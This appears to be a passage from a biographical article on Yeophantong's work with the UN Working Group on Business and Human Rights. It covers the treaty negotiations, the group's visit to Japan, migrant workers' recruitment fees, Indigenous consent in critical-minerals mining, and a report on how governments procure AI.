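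Governments also disagreed about the treaty as a whole. Mexico, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia were among its strong supporters. The European Union backed an international framework but wanted to avoid "unnecessary burdens" on companies, while the Gulf states preferred voluntary commitments and wanted to protect investment treaties. The *UK Statement for the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* stressed the government's commitment to the Guiding Principles and pointed to a domestic review of responsible business conduct.

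On the other side, the Treaty Alliance's *Joint General Statement* (2025), delivered for a broad coalition of campaign groups, called for a strong treaty to end "corporate impunity". Campaigners also warned against weakening the draft to win consensus, and they have reason to worry, because a treaty that every state can accept might add little to the Guiding Principles. But a stronger one might fail to attract the countries where many multinationals have their headquarters. Yeophantong's position doesn't remove that difficulty, because a treaty can follow the Principles closely and still leave open how much liability companies should face.

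The session ended with a plan for further work in 2026, according to GANHRI, the global alliance of national human rights institutions. The consultations that covered the Dyson case followed in April.

### The 2025 Forum

The Forum on Business and Human Rights met in Geneva from 24 to 26 November 2025. More than 4,600 people from 146 countries took part in person or online, a record, according to ISHR, a Geneva organisation that supports human rights defenders. Yeophantong was still chair of the Working Group at the time if her second period lasted until the end of December. The record attendance can't be credited to her alone. The UN human rights office organises the Forum, and the Working Group guides and chairs it, according to the Group's report on an earlier meeting.

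Despite the turnout, the UN's cash shortage meant fewer sessions, and the High Commissioner for Human Rights said his office was "in survival mode". Chris Owalla, a Kenyan environmental defender, said visa refusals were keeping African defenders out of meetings like this one. The Working Group can raise these problems with governments, but it does not control the UN's budget or Swiss visas.

The argument about voluntary rules continued at the Forum. Monica Ndoen, an Indigenous defender from Indonesia, said that free, prior and informed consent was poorly respected. This is the right of Indigenous Peoples to agree to or refuse a project that affects them, before it starts and with full information. A representative of the clothing company H&M said that companies should build the protection of defenders into their due diligence. ISHR concluded from the session that voluntary commitments are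 not enough and that binding rules are needed.

Attack figures lend some support to that view. ISHR's *Dialogue on enhancing the protection of human rights defenders* (2026) cites more than 7,000 reported attacks since 2015 on people who raised concerns about harm linked to business, including nearly 800 in the previous year. The figures show that existing guidance has not stopped the violence, but not how much a treaty would reduce it, especially where the state takes part in the attacks or refuses to investigate them.

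### The mandate after 2026

In July 2026 the Human Rights Council extended the Working Group's mandate for three years without a vote. The resolution asks the group to keep guiding and chairing the Forum, and asks the High Commissioner to hold a yearly consultation on how states and others are applying the Guiding Principles, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-Second Regular Session after Adopting 28 Resolutions*. The renewal keeps the group running until 2029 but doesn't extend Yeophantong's own term.

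She was still a member in June 2026, according to the UN Human Rights Council (2026). Olawuyi, the most recent chair on record, held the post that month. If he began in January and served the usual six months, another member took over on 1 July and was chair when the next Forum met that November.

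## Reports of the Working Group during her membership

Yeophantong's Deakin University profile lists two Working Group reports, one on a visit to Japan (A/HRC/56/55/Add.1) and one on migrant workers (A/80/171). Both are joint publications, but she was one of the two members who went to Japan, and she presented the report on migrant workers as chair. In December 2024 she also signed a paper of her own on mining and Indigenous Peoples, which is the best evidence of what she personally wants governments and companies to do.

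### The visit to Japan

Yeophantong and Olawuyi visited Japan at the government's invitation from 24 July to 4 August 2023, a few weeks after he took over from her as chair. In five places, including Osaka and Fukushima, they met with ministries, trade unions, journalists and companies such as Sony and Uniqlo. The findings are in the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Visita al Japón* (2024), whose main text is in English.

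In 2020, Japan became the second country in the Asia-Pacific to adopt a national action plan on business and human rights, and in 2022 it published guidelines on supply chains. But the guidelines were voluntary, and many people outside Tokyo had never heard of the plan. Big multinationals understood the Guiding Principles well, but small and medium-sized companies, which make up 99.7% of Japanese businesses and provide about 70% of jobs, mostly did not.

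Most of the businesses that the two members met wanted the government to make human rights due diligence compulsory. They thought this would put competitors on an equal footing, and that small companies would otherwise have little reason to practise it. Their view differed sharply from the business lobby's position in the treaty negotiations, though companies that agree to meet UN experts are probably keener on the subject than most. About half of the Japanese companies in a 2021 government survey said they already practised due diligence. The report gives the figure as 52% of 392 companies, which looks like a mistake, since 392 is 52% of the 760 companies that it elsewhere says the survey covered.

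The Working Group was most critical about access to remedy in Japan. The country is one of only eight OECD members without a national human rights institution. The office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinationals had taken up 15 cases in 23 years. The law protecting whistle-blowers excludes self-employed people, including actors, and sets no penalty for companies that retaliate against whistle-blowers.

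Those gaps were evident in the entertainment industry. Allegations of sexual exploitation and abuse at the talent agency Johnny and Associates, now Smile-Up, involved several hundred performers, and according to the report, media companies had been implicated in covering up such scandals for decades. By the time of the report, Smile-Up had offered compensation to 282 people and had paid 201 of the 206 who accepted. The Working Group called it unacceptable that the payments did not cover legal fees. It also advised the agency's business partners to use their influence before cutting ties, presumably because they could not press for better treatment of victims after leaving.

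In Fukushima, workers described being forced into the nuclear clean-up to pay off debts, under as many as five layers of subcontractors. Some who later developed cancer had to prove that radiation had caused it, even though their employment records didn't accurately show their exposure. The group recommended reversing the burden of proof in claims against businesses.

Much of this evidence is testimony, and two people on a 12-day visit could not have investigated every allegation. The report usually marks testimony with the words "heard" or "was informed". Its findings are better supported where official figures agree with the testimony, as they do on migrant labour.

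The Working Group mainly recommended a law requiring due diligence, an independent human rights institution and a ban on discrimination, with penalties for violations. When the group presented the report in June 2024, Oike thanked the members on behalf of the Japanese government in *Interactive dialogue with Working Group on the issue of human rights* (2024). In *Oral Statement on the Working Group on Business and Human Right's Report*, Nihongi (2024) spoke for the campaign group Human Rights Now and as a survivor of sexual abuse in the entertainment industry. He urged Japan to adopt the due diligence law and establish the human rights institution.

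### Migrant workers

The Japan visit also covered the technical intern training programme, which officially exists to teach skills but supplies much of the labour that Japanese companies can't find at home. In 2022 the authorities found 7,247 employers in the programme liable for illegal practices, including unpaid wages and breaches of safety rules. *Labour migration, business and human rights* deals with similar abuses of migrant workers around the world.

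Yeophantong presented the report to the UN General Assembly on 24 October 2025 and said migrant workers "remain among the least protected". According to the Working Group's *UN experts call on businesses to take stronger action* (2025), the report found forced labour, debt bondage, unsafe housing, discrimination and violence. It also found that distrust, fear of reprisals and not knowing their rights keep many victims from seeking redress. Governments had made formal progress but often did not apply the standards they had accepted.

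The group had asked for evidence by the end of April 2025, before Yeophantong's second period as chair seems to have begun, so the fact that she presented the report is little indication of how much of it she wrote. Solidarity Network with Migrants Japan (2025) sent information on seven issues, and the Japanese government also made a submission. Some of the network's concerns appear in a footnote to the report's paragraph on temporary labour programmes.

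Suppose a woman borrows money to pay an agency in her own country for a place in a Japanese factory. Under the Guiding Principles, her government should regulate the agency, because it has a duty to protect her from abuse by companies. After its 2023 visit, the Working Group recommended that Japan abolish recruitment fees for interns. The factory and any brand that buys from it should find out how the factory's agents recruit and what they charge, because due diligence extends to harm linked to a company through its business relationships.

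The simplest rule is that migrant workers should pay nothing for their recruitment. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Dhaka Principles for Migration With Dignity* calls this the Employer Pays Principle. The institute points out that a company can pay its workers a living wage and they may still have to spend the money on recruitment debts.

If she has already paid, she arrives in debt and can't easily afford to quit. Her visa may make quitting even harder. The Working Group's report says that permits tied to one employer restrict workers' freedom of movement, and that workers who lose the job also lose their legal right to stay. At this stage the state should let her change employers and inspect workplaces for forced labour. The factory must let her keep her passport and pay her as much as Japanese colleagues who do the same work.

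It should also repay the fee. Several large companies in Japan already require this of their suppliers, but preventing the fees is much better than repaying them. *When Policy Meets Reality* (Soto Bernal, Rende Taylor and Taylor, 2026) discusses treating suppliers as in breach of the Employer Pays Principle if their workers paid fees, even if the suppliers later reimburse them. This rule encourages suppliers to stop the fees altogether, but it might also give them a reason to hide fees that workers have already paid.

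If an intern at a Japanese factory is not paid for overtime, she has several places to complain. Japan's official body for the intern programme offers counselling in interns' own languages, and a separate platform for migrant workers takes complaints in nine languages. But people told Yeophantong and Olawuyi that the official counselling could be superficial and that they doubted inspections worked. The state has a duty to provide a procedure that can recover her wages. The factory must pay her and must not punish her for complaining. The brand should press the factory to pay and end its contract with the factory only as a last resort, since the intern could then lose her job and her visa.

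Yeophantong wrote the foreword to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Migrant workers in global supply chains* (2026), but its figures and conclusions are the Centre's. The publication cites a benchmark of technology companies in which 96% banned recruitment fees in their supply chains, but only 13% disclosed any steps to enforce the ban. Workers in electronics cases from 2025, nearly all of them in Taiwan, reported paying up to US$6,600 for a job.

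The Centre recorded 747 cases of alleged abuse of migrant workers in 2025. Workers faced barriers to remedy in 27% of them, up from 23% in 2024 and 15% in 2023. The database depends on public reports, so part of that rise could come from better reporting of barriers. It also misses many cases, which the Centre attributes to restrictions on speech and the media and to unequal power.

Japan is replacing the intern programme with Employment for Skill Development. The change partly meets the Working Group's request, but the Solidarity Network objects that workers still can't change employers for the first one or two years. The woman in the example could have to stay with a bad employer for two years unless the rules made an exception for her. The Working Group acknowledged Japan's improvements and noted these concerns, but did not examine them at length.

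In a supportive speech in New York, the Permanent Mission of Thailand to the United Nations said that Thailand was already acting in line with the report's recommendations. But the Centre's analysis quotes a 15-year-old from Myanmar, working on a farm in Thailand, who earned about US$3 a day and was paid nothing on days when there was no picking. The case shows why such a speech is weak evidence of change, though one case can't show how well Thailand enforces its laws.

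### Indigenous Peoples and consent

Free, prior and informed consent, the right of Indigenous Peoples to agree to or refuse a project, also came up in Japan. People there told the Working Group that the government had leased state forests for large wind farms and resorts without the consent of the Ainu, the Indigenous people of northern Japan. Developers had to notify local residents to qualify for renewable energy subsidies, but the group stressed that notifying people is different from obtaining their consent. Ainu people had also sued for the right to fish for salmon in rivers, which the law allowed them to do only for cultural and ritual purposes.

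Yeophantong developed the point in her own paper a few months after that report appeared. *Upholding Indigenous Peoples' rights in the context of critical minerals extraction* (Yeophantong, 2024), written for an online UN expert meeting, discusses the metals that batteries and other clean technologies need. She introduced herself as the Working Group's vice-chair and drew on its work, including a 2023 report on the extractive sector and visits to Argentina and Colombia, but each page carries a notice that the views are the author's.

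She accepts that the world has to move to renewable energy quickly. But she argues that many of the minerals needed for this lie under Indigenous land, so people already hit hard by climate change could also be harmed by efforts to address it. Companies therefore need the community's consent, not just a government's permission or a deal with individual landowners. That consent has to continue throughout the project.

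Her main proposal for governments is a due diligence law that explicitly requires this consent and a fair share of the benefits. She also wants companies to publish their contracts and the effects of their projects. Benefit-sharing agreements should be open to scrutiny because companies can otherwise use them to pressure a community. States should also address the imbalance in expertise by helping communities get legal and financial advice before they negotiate.

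The usual procedure of asking for consent doesn't work for Indigenous groups living in voluntary isolation, because a company can't ask them without making the contact they have chosen to avoid. Yeophantong proposes a strict no-contact rule and protection of their territory from encroachment, which in practice should rule out mining there.

Four mining industry organisations were proposing a single standard for the sector, and she wanted it to include consent explicitly. She said it would be "regrettable" if a planned ASEAN declaration on environmental rights failed to acknowledge Indigenous Peoples. She also asked states to support a binding treaty on business and human rights that accords with the Guiding Principles. Ten months later, speaking in Geneva as chair, she took the same position, so that speech probably reflected her own view as well as the group's.

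Her appeal to companies' self-interest is less convincing. She argues that respecting Indigenous rights "makes good business sense" because lawsuits, delays and costs are mounting for companies that don't. That may be true where courts are independent and communities can afford lawyers. But in her own earlier research, the pipelines in Myanmar began operating despite protests, and a court jailed some of the protesters. A company that expects this kind of support from a government has much less to fear from ignoring a community, which strengthens the case for her proposed law but weakens the case for relying on self-interest.

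The paper also leaves open who speaks for a community whose members disagree about a mine. Yeophantong praises communities that write their own consent procedures. Such procedures could help by settling in advance who decides and how, but they would be less useful if a faction rejected them. She also recommends projects that Indigenous communities wholly or partly own. Ownership would give them more control than compensation does, but would expose them to some of the financial risk.

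In June 2026 the Working Group presented guidance on free, prior and informed consent in business activities, alongside a report on agribusiness and food security. Both appear in the UN Human Rights Council agenda as the work of the whole group. Yeophantong may well have had a significant part in the guidance, since she had written about consent only 18 months earlier, but Olawuyi, who was chair by then, introduced it.

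### Capacity-building

Yeophantong presented the group's 2023 report on capacity-building in the last week of her first period as chair. Capacity-building covers the training, practical guidance, staff and money that people need to apply the Guiding Principles. Governments can easily support it because it requires little of companies that don't want to change.

The visit to Japan a month later showed the need for capacity-building and its shortcomings. Companies asked for practical advice on running complaint procedures and withdrawing responsibly from a country. They also wanted auditors who understood human rights, and many small companies needed help with the basics. Judges often knew little about the Guiding Principles, which matters to workers whose claims depend on them. The Working Group referred readers to its work on capacity-building and suggested that campaign groups could provide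 some training.

But the companies themselves said that small businesses would have little incentive to adopt the Principles without stronger requirements. The group recommended a due diligence law for Japan as well as more training, presumably because training can help companies that want to find abuse in their supply chains but does much less about those that profit from not looking.

### Artificial intelligence

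Of the Working Group's reports, *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) is the least connected with Yeophantong. She was one of the five members responsible for it, but Jakulevičienė presented it as chair on 19 June 2025, according to the Geneva Centre. The report is for governments and companies that buy or use AI systems but don't develop them. A hospital or an employer can't avoid responsibility for a harmful system just because someone else built it.

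The group wanted governments to use their power as customers by checking an AI system's effects on human rights before buying it and making disclosure a condition of the purchase. One model was Chile, which asks suppliers in its standard tender documents to test for bias and provide statistical measures of fairness. The group also reported an urgent need for independent bodies to audit AI systems and for better training of the officials who buy them, because these officials often know far less than the sellers.

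The report said that some uses of AI are incompatible with human rights whatever the safeguards, and that even human oversight does not make every automated decision desirable. It criticised the European Union's AI Act for letting companies export systems that are banned inside the EU, and for exempting police and migration authorities from publishing details of their high-risk systems.

Shimizu (2025) said in *Interactive Dialogue with Working Group on Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises* that Japan particularly welcomed the report. The report's most obvious weakness is that it deals mainly with "narrow AI", systems designed for specific tasks. Many organisations now buy general-purpose models and decide later how to use them, so a check at the time of purchase can miss the use that causes harm. They would need to repeat the check each time they used the model for a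 new purpose.
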